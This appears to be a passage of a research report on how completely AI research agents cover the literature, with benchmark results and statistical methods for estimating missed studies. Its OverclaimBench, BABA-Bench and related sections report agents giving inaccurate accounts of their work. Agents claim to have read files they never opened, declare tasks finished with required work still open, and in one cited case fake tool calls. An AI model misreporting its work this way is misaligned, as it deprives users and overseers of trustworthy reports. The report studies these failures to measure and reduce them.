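In the invented case from earlier, the search tool can reach 40 of the 60 relevant studies, so ρ is one third. If 28 of the 40 support a claim and 12 contradict it, A is 0.4 and the range runs from −0.07 to 0.60. So although 70% of the reachable studies support the claim, a small majority of all 60 could contradict it. At least 31 of the 40 would have to support the claim to guarantee it a majority whatever the missing 20 found.

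The range is too wide to be useful when the agent can't reach most of the pool. In a simulation where the agent always picked the top-ranked document, it could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The ranges contained the true value in all 16,000 simulated cases, but they covered about 96% of the scale. The range would also be too wide for an agent that always opens the top results for its queries.

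Calculating the range also requires a count of the unreachable documents. When ρ is unknown, Xiao and colleagues suggest trying several values, which at least shows how large the unseen share would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

### How often researchers leave out contrary evidence

Human researchers also cite selectively. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures those muscles. He mapped the 675 citations linking all 242 English-language papers indexed in PubMed that addressed the claim.

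Greenberg found citation bias against papers that weakened the claim, along with other distortions that gave it unfounded authority. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog on academic publishing, notes that four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory, and that two of those used the same data without citing each other. He found the same distortions in grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, sometimes used to justify requests for money.

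If authors in a field seldom cite contrary papers, an agent could follow every reference it sees and still collect a set of papers that underrepresents the contrary evidence.

Greenberg examined one claim, which he may have picked because something looked wrong. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) covered a broader sample of 1,523 randomised trials, published between 1963 and 2004 and included in 227 meta-analyses. Each trial report could have cited the earlier trials in the same meta-analysis, but the typical report cited fewer than a quarter of them.

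A newer study, *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* (Jia et al., 2023), suggests that practice has improved. It examined 4,003 trials on questions that a systematic review had covered at least two years earlier. About 40% cited no earlier systematic review, though the share that did cite one rose over the period. Trials in journals that required such a citation were no more likely to include one.

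These rates are not directly comparable with those for agents, because the introduction to a trial report is not a literature review and may cite one good review in place of ten trials. But together with Greenberg's findings, the rates suggest that the published bibliographies used to test agents can be one-sided as well as incomplete.

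## What agents read compared with what they say they read

Researchers can count one kind of omission without an expert's list by comparing an agent's report with its transcript. The transcript shows which files or pages entered the agent's context, the text available to the model as it works. If no line of a file appeared there, any claim by the agent to have read it is false.

If an agent found 30 relevant studies, opened 20, and claimed to have reviewed all 30, a reader with the transcript could refute the claim in minutes.

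### Folders of files with planted defects

Smyth and colleagues made this comparison in OverclaimBench, published in September 2026. They gave agents a folder of files to review and asked for a one-page brief. Three folders held code: 100 files for a security audit, 100 for an infrastructure review and 221 for a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two held text and are closer to a literature review. One had 240 mathematical proofs to vet, and the other had 519 documents from a software team's backlog to turn into a plan.

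Each folder fit within the context window of all eight commercial models, so none of them had to skip files for lack of room. Those models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything, and included a request to report how they had scoped the review.

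A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of a tool that the agent or one of its subagents used. Software matched the lines without any model's judgement. When some files were untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the finished report with the lists of touched and untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or claimed a complete review.

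In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The last three columns below are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
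| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
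| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Testing only for false statements isn't enough. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest explicit false claims, but about three quarters of its incomplete reviews would still have misled a reader, because it often didn't mention that they were incomplete. When Claude Opus 5's reviews were incomplete, it always either claimed they were complete or admitted they weren't.

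In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. An agent can also mislead readers by leaving something out. In a report on the payments service, GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". Compiling a file doesn't put its text in front of the model, and the report didn't mention that the agent had never opened 85 of them.

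An agent needs only a few lines to say honestly how much it read. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by subfolder, and called the 113 unread proofs in the largest subfolder "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

### What the unread files contained

An unread file might not matter, so Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four serious defects in each folder before running any agents. One defect was a fraud alarm whose response had been switched off. They recorded every line needed to spot each defect and checked that a model given only the relevant files would report it.

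| Type of run | Chances to report a defect | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 650 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed a complete review | 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The misses came mostly from what the agents didn't read, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others.

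Agents that admitted they had not read everything did worst at finding defects. This isn't evidence against honesty, because admissions were more common in the proof task, where defects were also harder to spot. A user who is told that 113 proofs went unread knows to look at them, whereas one who is wrongly told that the agent read everything would take the absence of reported defects as a good sign. Runs that misled the reader account for 58% of all missed defects.

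A model can read a defect and not report it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to check, in the runs where it approved the proof, it had restated the flawed step in its correct form without noting any change. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory. If agents read studies the same way, they would be most likely to omit unexpected results, because they would report what such studies usually find. Nobody has shown that this happens in literature reviews, but it could lead agents to omit counterevidence from sources they had opened and cited.

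### Requiring or forbidding subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether splitting the reading among subagents would leave fewer files unread. They ran three Claude and three GPT models for a further 1,200 runs in total, telling the agents to delegate substantial parts of the review in half of the runs and to do everything themselves in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
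|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the reader | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With subagents, the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the set-up with subagents is the better choice. But when a review from that set-up is incomplete, it is even less likely to include a warning. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading, shown in the last row, rose clearly in the Claude models and stayed close to 100% in the GPT models.

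Part of the rise could come from selection, since delegation presumably fixed the easier reviews and left the harder ones incomplete. The lead agent may also know less about what its review covers when subagents do the reading. Smyth and colleagues point out that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without checking them. The same could happen in research systems that assign each subquestion to a separate agent.

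### How far these rates carry over

The rates come from tests on folders of files, but research agents work on the open web. A folder has a known number of files, so an agent can find out how many are left, and a checker can tell which ones it skipped. The nearest equivalent in research is a user who uploads a set of papers and asks for a synthesis, as in the Spanish plume test, where Codex cited 27 of the 102 papers it received. In an open search, a checker can use the transcript to find false claims about the sources an agent retrieved, but not to determine how many sources there were to retrieve.

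Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks demanding, with nested folders and evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews, and an agent summarising five papers would probably do much better. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

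However, a file counts as touched if the agent reads a single line, so this measure can overstate how much agents read. Only 19.3% of runs read every line, and among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. One GPT-5.6-sol run reported having read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the text, and still counted as complete. Agents read least deeply in the two text tasks, which had the largest folders.

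The coverage labels depend on the model judge. Smyth and colleagues had it grade each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of those runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report claimed full coverage or failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the combined misleading rate. The judge could still be consistently wrong, so a comparison with human readers would be more convincing. The researchers have not published the folders or the planted defects because future models could learn them, so outsiders need approved access to repeat the test exactly.

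A transcript can be unreliable. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. An audit should therefore use records captured by the surrounding software, not a log that the agent can write to.

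There is some evidence that agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2026), who looked for misaligned behaviour in 20,574 real coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of the episodes they found. Because this is a share of episodes and not of sessions, it doesn't show how often misreporting happens.

### Stopping with work still open

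*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested how agents that stop early account for the unfinished part of a task. It used 47 simulated cases based on real work by patient advocates, who help patients get care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. Fourteen models each worked on every case three times, for 1,974 runs. An agent could take up to 150 actions and ended the case by calling a "finish" tool with a summary.

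Agents failed to reach all the required outcomes in 1,053 runs. In 744 of these (71%), the agent called finish while required work was still open, and it reached the action limit in only 219. Nearly all agents that finished early had done some work. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 46 actions per case on average, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached the limit.

Reviewers who did not know the model or the result then read the final summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Completion claims from Claude Opus 5 were right 88% of the time, compared with 30% for the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The 32% is approximate because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48) and a third of all summaries were left out for mixing finished and unfinished work.

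These false claims may be more innocent than those in OverclaimBench, because Vasudevan and colleagues hid the list of required outcomes, and an agent that doesn't know about a remaining step can honestly believe it has finished. When they gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a procedural rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. An agent searching a literature similarly has no list of the studies it still has to find.

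Software agents show the same confidence when they fail. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes 45 command-line tasks that an agent running on the model Kimi K3 failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases, it had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside its own work. Looking only at failures exaggerates the pattern, because an agent that detects a problem often fixes it and succeeds.

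*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) shows how early an agent can stop searching. Agents had to buy the one product in a simulated shop that best met a user's request. Some shops displayed results neutrally, and others used common sales techniques such as sponsored placement. In the hardest version, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol with a high reasoning setting chose the best product in 90% of attempts in the neutral shop and in none of 50 attempts in the shop that used sales techniques. In all 50 failures, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product.

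Li and colleagues also moved a single inferior product into a sponsored slot, changing nothing else. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it every time and bought it 48 times. As in the experiments that reversed the order of documents, the ranking changed the conclusion although the available evidence was the same.

Shopping agents often said they had searched enough whether or not they succeeded, so the statement is weak evidence of success. Stopping early also looks worse in shopping tasks than it would in a request for "the main studies", because finding the cheapest of 2,112 laptops requires checking all of them or sorting them reliably. A request for all the studies on a question is more like the shopping task.

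Agents that document software make similar omissions. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,267 changes that agents proposed to user documentation. In 33.1% of them, the agent had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. In 30.1%, it had updated the first suitable page and left other affected pages out of date. Only 6.1% contained invented content, so a reviewer looking just for fabrication would have passed most of the faulty changes.

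### Judging the evidence and deciding to stop

Agents can also search too long in the wrong place. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents answer questions with a search tool that the researchers could make return irrelevant text. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. The others were mostly still searching when their eight actions ran out.

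Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them voluntarily. When the software forced it to answer, it got 114 right, so it could often have answered correctly without being forced.

Zhang and colleagues tried giving agents more information about when to stop. Stating a budget mostly led the smaller models to answer at their last permitted action, and doubling the budget led them to answer at the new last action. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt partly worked for some models. Showing the three smallest models a running count of their useless results did not make them use it to decide when to stop. A software limit worked for every model by allowing an agent only to answer once it had judged five results useless.

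In one variation, the researchers added a second, working search tool and suggested that the models use it when the main one was not useful. The main tool failed throughout. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched at the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action. A research agent that kept querying the wrong database in this way would use up its searches without reaching the right one.

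The models that failed most clearly in this experiment are small and old, and Claude Sonnet 5 did base its decision to stop partly on the evidence without help. The experiment still shows that an agent's stopping point can be a poor sign of how it judged the evidence, so a reader can't assume that an agent stopped searching because it thought it had found enough.

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied agents that stop too early in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*. They used 215 questions whose answers each had to meet at least three independent conditions, such as an athlete's birthplace, team and year of retirement. For each condition, a model judge tracked whether the pages the agent had retrieved supported it and whether the agent's reasoning treated it as met. They use the term "illusory completion" for cases where an agent ends the task as if it had solved it, though at least one condition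 is still unverified or contradicted.

The failure took four forms, which could occur together in one run. An agent might assert without evidence that a condition held, overlook a page that refuted it, or repeat searches that found nothing new and then give up. It might also stop without ever addressing the condition, which means it skipped a subquestion in the middle of a search.

Ko and colleagues then built a tracker, LiveLedger, that showed the agent after each step which conditions the evidence supported. They tested it on Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained for long searches, and on two of OpenAI's open-weight models with a simple search prompt. They also tried making the larger OpenAI model search for longer.

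| Agent | Correct answers | Answers with an unverified condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| with the tracker | 58.9% | 51.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% |
| with the tracker | 41.4% | 57.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| with longer searches | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| with the tracker | 50.7% | 49.8% |

The tracker helped the larger model a lot, the smaller one a little, and the agent that was best to begin with hardly at all. Longer searches reduced unverified answers almost as much as the tracker did but improved accuracy only slightly. Ko and colleagues found that longer searches mostly confirmed answers that were already right, while the tracker led agents to consider other candidates.

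An answer can be correct even if the agent left a condition unverified, and 19.1% of all Tongyi DeepResearch's answers were of this kind. The term "illusory completion" is also too strong for what the method shows. The method counts an agent that never mentions a condition as deluded about it, but the agent may have forgotten the condition or taken a chance. Human checkers agreed with the judge's detection of unverified answers 93% of the time, which supports the counts but is little evidence of what the agents believed.

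### Rewards, generalisation, budgets and tracking

There are four competing explanations for the gap between what agents read and what they say they read. Training may reward the appearance of success, agents may have learned a habit from easy tasks that fails on long ones, they may have learned to stop early because their budgets were limited, or they may lose track of what they have read.

Limited budgets explain why agents leave files unread better than they explain why agents falsely report reading them. In OverclaimBench, every run ended on its own, and the commercial models had room for the whole folder. Most incomplete runs by the patient advocates also ended well before the limit. Agents could keep a habit learned under short training budgets even when given larger ones, as they did in experiments that Smyth and colleagues cite. But admitting a gap takes only one sentence, so a shortage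 of time or space can hardly explain why agents don't do it.

Poor tracking is a better-supported explanation. The tracker built by Ko and colleagues cut unverified answers by a third in one model, and agents were less open about incomplete reviews when they delegated work. An agent might also print an entire folder with one command, receive only the start of the output and conclude it had seen everything. However, in OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the folder claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If poor tracking were the main cause, false claims should be concentrated in nearly complete reviews, where an agent might easily forget a few files.

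Long runs can force an agent to compress its earlier history, which might make it forget what it skipped, but in *Finding the Right Fit* compression happened in only one of 63 command-line tasks. Vasudevan and colleagues gave their agents a file, updated after each action, of everything they had found and done, and the agents still finished early and claimed too much. However, the file did not show what remained to be done, which was the information that helped in the study by Ko and colleagues.

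The two explanations based on training are harder to tell apart. The theory of training under partial observation predicts that graders who can't see the work will reward false claims of completion. The incentive to make such claims grows with the length of the task, because longer tasks take more effort to complete but no more effort to claim as complete. Smyth and colleagues note that METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks.

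The alternative explanation, goal misgeneralisation, does not require training to have rewarded false reports. If every training task was short enough that the model always did what it reported, a model that had learned to do the work and one that had learned to report doing it would have behaved identically in training. They would differ only on long tasks after release. Both explanations predict honest reports on easy folders and false ones on tedious folders, which matches Smyth and colleagues' finding that simpler folders did not produce the behaviour.

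Training records could show which cause is responsible. If a model earned high rewards for false claims during training, the reward is implicated. If it never did, the habit must have spread from cases where the model had done what it claimed. A better-informed grader would fix the first problem, but the second also requires training tasks long enough for a model's claims to differ from the work it did. Smyth and colleagues did not test either cause.

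*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports that agents controlling simulated bodies sometimes declared success before making any progress. The researchers concluded that behaviour couldn't show whether such an agent misjudged its situation or used the success report as a default way to exit. Some models also failed to report success when they had achieved it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but didn't report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. An incentive to claim success would not by itself produce these missed reports, at least in this weaker model.

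Questioning an agent after its report would help identify why the report is false. If the agent can list the files it skipped, it kept track of what it read, and the fault lies in what it chose to report. Smyth and colleagues did not ask such questions because they did not want agents to suspect a test. For now, the most plausible main cause of the false reports is training that does not distinguish claimed work from finished work, with poor tracking as a contributing cause, but most of the evidence is indirect.

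### What developers report and have tried

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. In it, OpenAI says its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, who summarise this account, OpenAI responded by training on tasks that could not be completed and rewarding the model for admitting failure. OpenAI had little reason to invent an unflattering explanation, but the explanation concerns only one model and outsiders can't check it.

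The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change. They claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the reader in 93.6%. This suggests that honesty about impossible tasks carries over poorly to long and boring ones, though it doesn't show that the training failed, because no version without it was tested. An agent that skips 100 files gets no error to report, as it would with a broken tool.

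According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. The companies don't use a shared test, so their documents can't replace a comparison like OverclaimBench. Both labels describe claims, and a test limited to claims would miss agents that leave a gap unmentioned, as Grok-4.6 usually did.

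*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, proposes a different kind of training, in which a model follows its answer with a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps its reward for the answer even when it confesses to having cheated, so it loses no reward by admitting a gap.

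The argument is that honesty is the easier way to earn the reward for the confession. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader does better by cheating on the task. Even if it could also fool the confession judge half the time, it should still confess if the judge would accept an honest confession more than half the time. Confirming one admitted fault is easier for the judge than finding every hidden one.

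After a newer round of this training, confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, it more often named the misbehaviour as the reason it had failed an objective, where it had previously been unsure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, of deliberate underperformance, but Barak and colleagues found that most of those cases were borderline. The post is informal, comes from the method's developers and does not test whether models confess to not having read a source.

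This training doesn't change the report itself, so for research reports, the user would have to see the confession too. A confession covers only what the model is aware of, so an agent that lost count of what it had read, or trusted a subagent's inaccurate account, would confess honestly and still be wrong. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer truthfully only the questions someone thought to ask.

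## Estimating coverage when no complete list exists

An agent can't list the studies it never found, but a user can estimate how many it missed by testing it on papers the user already knows, comparing two searches, or sampling the records the agent rejected. Each estimate depends on an assumption about studies nobody has seen. The invented case is useful here because we know that 60 relevant studies exist, the search tool can reach 40 of them, and the agent finds 30.

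### Holding back papers known to be relevant

A user who already knows some relevant papers can leave them out of the request and count how many the agent finds. If it finds 17 of 20, its estimated recall is 85%.

Twenty seed papers are a small sample. If they were a random draw from all the relevant studies, an agent that found 17 of them would have a 95% interval for true recall of about 64% to 95%. Finding 85 of 100 would narrow the interval to 77% to 91%. An agent that found all 20 could still have a recall of only 84%. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* that nobody has established how many seeds are enough. Published tests of search filters have used anywhere from 15 to 1,347.

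With the transcript, the user can also count how many seeds reached each step. If 17 seeds appeared in the search results, the agent opened 16, and the report cites six, more searching would barely help, because the agent left out most of the seeds after opening them.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and seeds are seldom a random sample, because people mostly know the famous papers. Suppose 20 of the 60 studies are famous and 40 are obscure, and the agent finds 17 of the famous ones and 13 of the obscure ones. Its recall is 30 of 60, or 50%. A user whose seeds are the 20 famous studies would measure 85%, and even the lower end of the interval would be above the true recall.

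Lagisz and colleagues therefore advise collecting seeds before designing the search, from many kinds of sources, such as earlier reviews, personal collections, experts' recommendations and citation trails. They advise against using the databases that will be searched, since seeds from those are already within the search's reach. Few researchers report such tests. Lagisz and colleagues surveyed 100 systematic reviews and 100 protocols (advance plans) for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, all from 2022. Only one review and one protocol reported a test against known studies.

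When a database doesn't contain a seed, Lagisz and colleagues exclude that seed from the database's score, because no choice of search terms could have found it. This makes sense for improving search terms, but it overstates coverage for someone who wants to know what a report is missing. If the 20 seeds were a random draw from the 60 studies, about seven would be out of the agent's reach, and it would find about ten of the other 13. Its score would be about 75% excluding the seven and 50% including them. Reporting both numbers is better, because the gap between them shows how much the agent misses through lack of access. Lagisz and colleagues also treat seeds missing from a database as a sign that the search may need another source.

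A seed doesn't test the agent's search if the request lists it, because the agent can copy it into the report. The agent can also follow the references in a listed seed to find others, so showing it some of the seeds can raise its score on the rest. A user who wants to give examples of relevant papers can split the set, show the agent one part and score it only on the other. Zhang, Babar and Tell suggest a similar split in *Identifying relevant studies in software engineering* (2011), because reviewers use known papers both to write search terms and to test them.

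Repeated testing also makes a seed set less reliable as a measure of coverage. Lagisz and colleagues recommend reading the seeds a search missed, adding terms that would have caught them, and testing again. This improves the search, but after a few rounds it may find all the seeds because it was tuned to them. The final score should come from seeds that weren't used in the tuning.

### Lists that don't depend on memory

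Zhang, Babar and Tell propose a "quasi-gold standard" to replace seed sets of well-known papers, which they say reflect what the reviewers already know. The reviewers choose a few journals and conferences that matter to the topic, fix a period, and screen every paper published there in that period against written criteria. Independent experts check the choice of venues. The relevant papers the reviewers find form a complete list for those venues and years. The "quasi-sensitivity" of an automated search is the share of that list it finds.

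Suppose a user checks three years of issues from four journals and finds 12 relevant studies, of which the agent found seven. The agent's estimated recall is 58%. This is a much fairer test than a list of the user's favourite papers, because the 12 include obscure papers that nobody would have remembered. But the estimate strictly applies only to those journals and years. The best-known venues in a field are probably also the best indexed, so an agent is likely to do better there than on theses, reports and papers in neighbouring fields. If the four journals are among the best known, 58% is probably still too high for the whole literature, though by less than an estimate based on favourites.

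Screening whole journals by hand takes a lot of work. Unterkalmsteiner (2024), in *How good are my search strings?*, considers using an existing review as the quasi-gold standard instead, which takes much less. That standard omits whatever the review missed and anything published since, and the agent may find the review online.

A list can also come from pooling the relevant items found by several searches. A search's relative recall is the share of that pool it found. If one search finds 30 relevant studies, another finds 24 and they share 18, the pool contains 36 studies. The first search's relative recall is 30 out of 36, or 83%, and the second's is 67%. If 60 relevant studies exist in total, their true recall is 50% and 40%.

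Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, tested a search filter, a fixed set of search terms meant to pick out randomised trials in the medical database MEDLINE. Researchers usually compared such filters with a list made by reading journals by hand, but this team used the pooled trials from 105 Cochrane reviews instead. The reviewers had typically searched five databases, and most had also checked reference lists or asked experts. Of the 2,014 trials, 1,456 were in MEDLINE, and three versions of the filter retrieved 98%, 94% and 91% of those. That was about 70%, 68% and 66% of all 2,014 trials.

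Pooling many reviews keeps one bad review from distorting the estimate of recall. The broadest version of the filter retrieved every MEDLINE trial in 86 of the 105 reviews, but it missed ten trials in one of the others. Sampson and colleagues estimate that about 100 studies are enough for a usable test. If a search finds 90 of the 100, its true recall is probably within about six percentage points of 90%.

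Sampson and colleagues also warn that relative recall can be high while actual recall is close to zero, if every search in the pool missed most of the literature. Their test has a milder form of this problem. They included only reviews that had used the filter to search MEDLINE, so a trial that the filter missed could enter the pool only if the reviewers found it some other way. The 98% may therefore be partly a result of testing the filter on its own results. An earlier comparison with hand searching had put the filter's recall at 80%, although they suspect that some of that gap comes from trials outside MEDLINE.

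A reference list built from several runs of one agent has the same problem.

### Estimating the total from two searches

The pool of 36 studies can also help to estimate how many studies both searches missed, using capture-recapture, a method biologists have long used to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces the method to an 1896 study of fish migrating into a Danish fjord and applies it to literature searches.

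Let N be the unknown number of relevant studies, and let two searches find A and B of them. The first search finds a share A/N of the studies, and the second finds B/N. If the searches are independent and every study is equally easy to find, the share found by both should be the product of the two:

overlap / N = (A / N) × (B / N)

Solving for N gives

N = A × B / overlap.

Suppose two searches find 30 and 24 studies, and 18 studies appear in both. The second search found 18 of the first search's 30 studies, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the studies that exist, then the total, N, is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The two searches found 36 distinct studies, so about four are missing.

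This simple formula breaks down at the extremes. If every study in the shorter list is also in the longer one, it implies that nothing is missing, although both searches could have missed the same study. With no overlap, it gives an infinite total. It also provides no margin of error. Webster and Kemp instead work out how probable each possible total is, given what the two searches found, and take the average. When each searcher tries to find everything, the average number of missed items is

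missed = (A − overlap + 1) × (B − overlap + 1) / overlap.

For the two searches this is 13 × 7 / 18, or about 5.1. The standard deviation is the square root of

(A − overlap + 1) × (B − overlap + 1) × (A + 1) × (B + 1) / (overlap² × (overlap − 1)),

which comes to 3.6. So the best estimate is five missing studies, but two or nine would be unsurprising.

When searchers stop at a number fixed in advance, as when a user tells an agent to "find 30 papers", the denominator of the first formula changes from the overlap to the overlap minus 2. This raises the estimate to 5.7. The difference is small here but grows as the overlap shrinks.

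Small overlaps between lists make every version of the method unreliable. Webster and Kemp recalculated an example in which lists of 323 and 101 items shared only three. The estimated total was 11,014, with a standard deviation of 7,638. The method is much more precise when overlaps are larger. In a medical review, one author found 177 relevant papers, another found 265, and 171 were on both lists. Together they found 271 papers, and the formula estimates that they missed 3.9, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

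But both screeners in that review worked from the same set of about 8,000 records. The 3.9 is an estimate of how many relevant papers they both missed in that set, and it doesn't include relevant papers that the database search never returned.

Loe and Jensen (2018), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, checked the method against a later list. Two surveys of algorithms that find communities in networks appeared in 2007 and did not cite each other. One cited 43 directly relevant papers, the other cited 55, and 20 were in both. The formula gives an estimate of 118 papers, with a standard deviation of 14. A much larger survey from 2010 cited 112 papers from before 2008. The close match is encouraging, but it covers only one topic, and the 2010 survey may have missed papers too. Loe and Jensen rejected other pairs of surveys because later authors had cited earlier surveys or because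 the field had grown in between.

### When both searches miss the same studies

In the invented case, the two searches used the same tool. The corrected formula estimates that about 41 studies exist, so the 36 found would be 88% of them. There are actually 60, so the searches found 60%. The simple formula gives exactly 40, which is the number of studies the tool could find. It leaves out the other 20 because they had no chance of appearing in either search.

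According to Webster and Kemp, the method fails most dramatically when one group of items is much harder to find than the rest, because both searchers miss most of that group and overrate their coverage. Milder differences bias the estimate in the same direction. When famous studies appear in both lists and obscure ones in neither, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimated total. Webster and Kemp, as well as Loe and Jensen, therefore suggest treating the result as a lower limit on what is missing.

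The error can also go the other way. The table applies the simple formula to an agent's search that found 30 studies, paired with each of four possible second searches.

| Second search | Studies it finds | Shared with the first | Estimated total | Apparent coverage of both | True coverage of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, separate queries | 24 | 18 | 40 | 90% | 60% |
| Same tool, similar queries | 24 | 22 | 33 | 98% | 53% |
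| Search that can reach all 60 | 36 | 18 | 60 | 80% | 80% |
| Another database with 40 of the studies, 20 of them beyond the first tool's reach | 24 | 9 | 80 | 56% | 75% |

When similar queries return similar results, the second search finds fewer new studies and the user feels safer. The third row shows that the estimate can be right even if the first search is poor, as long as one of the two searches gives every study the same chance of being found. A careful human searcher with full library access might roughly achieve this. In the last row, each search covers studies that the other can't, so the overlap is too small and the estimate too high, which is the safer mistake for a reader worried about omissions.

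Splitting the work among agents inflates the estimate even more than the case in the last row. If one agent searches for benefits and another for harms, their lists hardly overlap because they were told to look for different things. The formula then gives a huge total that is useless for estimating coverage.

Both lists must also contain only relevant papers. Webster and Kemp assume that the searchers have agreed on what counts as relevant. If the first list contained six irrelevant papers in addition to its 30 studies, the estimate would rise from 40 to 48. An invented reference raises the estimate in the same way, because it will probably never appear in another search.

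### Running the same agent again

The easiest way to run a second search is to send the same request to the same agent again. Romanov and Niederer (2025) did this in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* with the deep research tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, naming the products but not the model versions. They gave each tool the same prompt three times. The prompt asked for "a number of" research articles on decomposition (splitting a problem into parts when prompting a model), including its applications in science.

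They compared every pair of runs by dividing the papers in both lists by the papers in either.

| Tool | Average overlap between two runs | Distinct papers over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 40 |
| Claude | 23% | 81 |
| Gemini | 9% | 66 |

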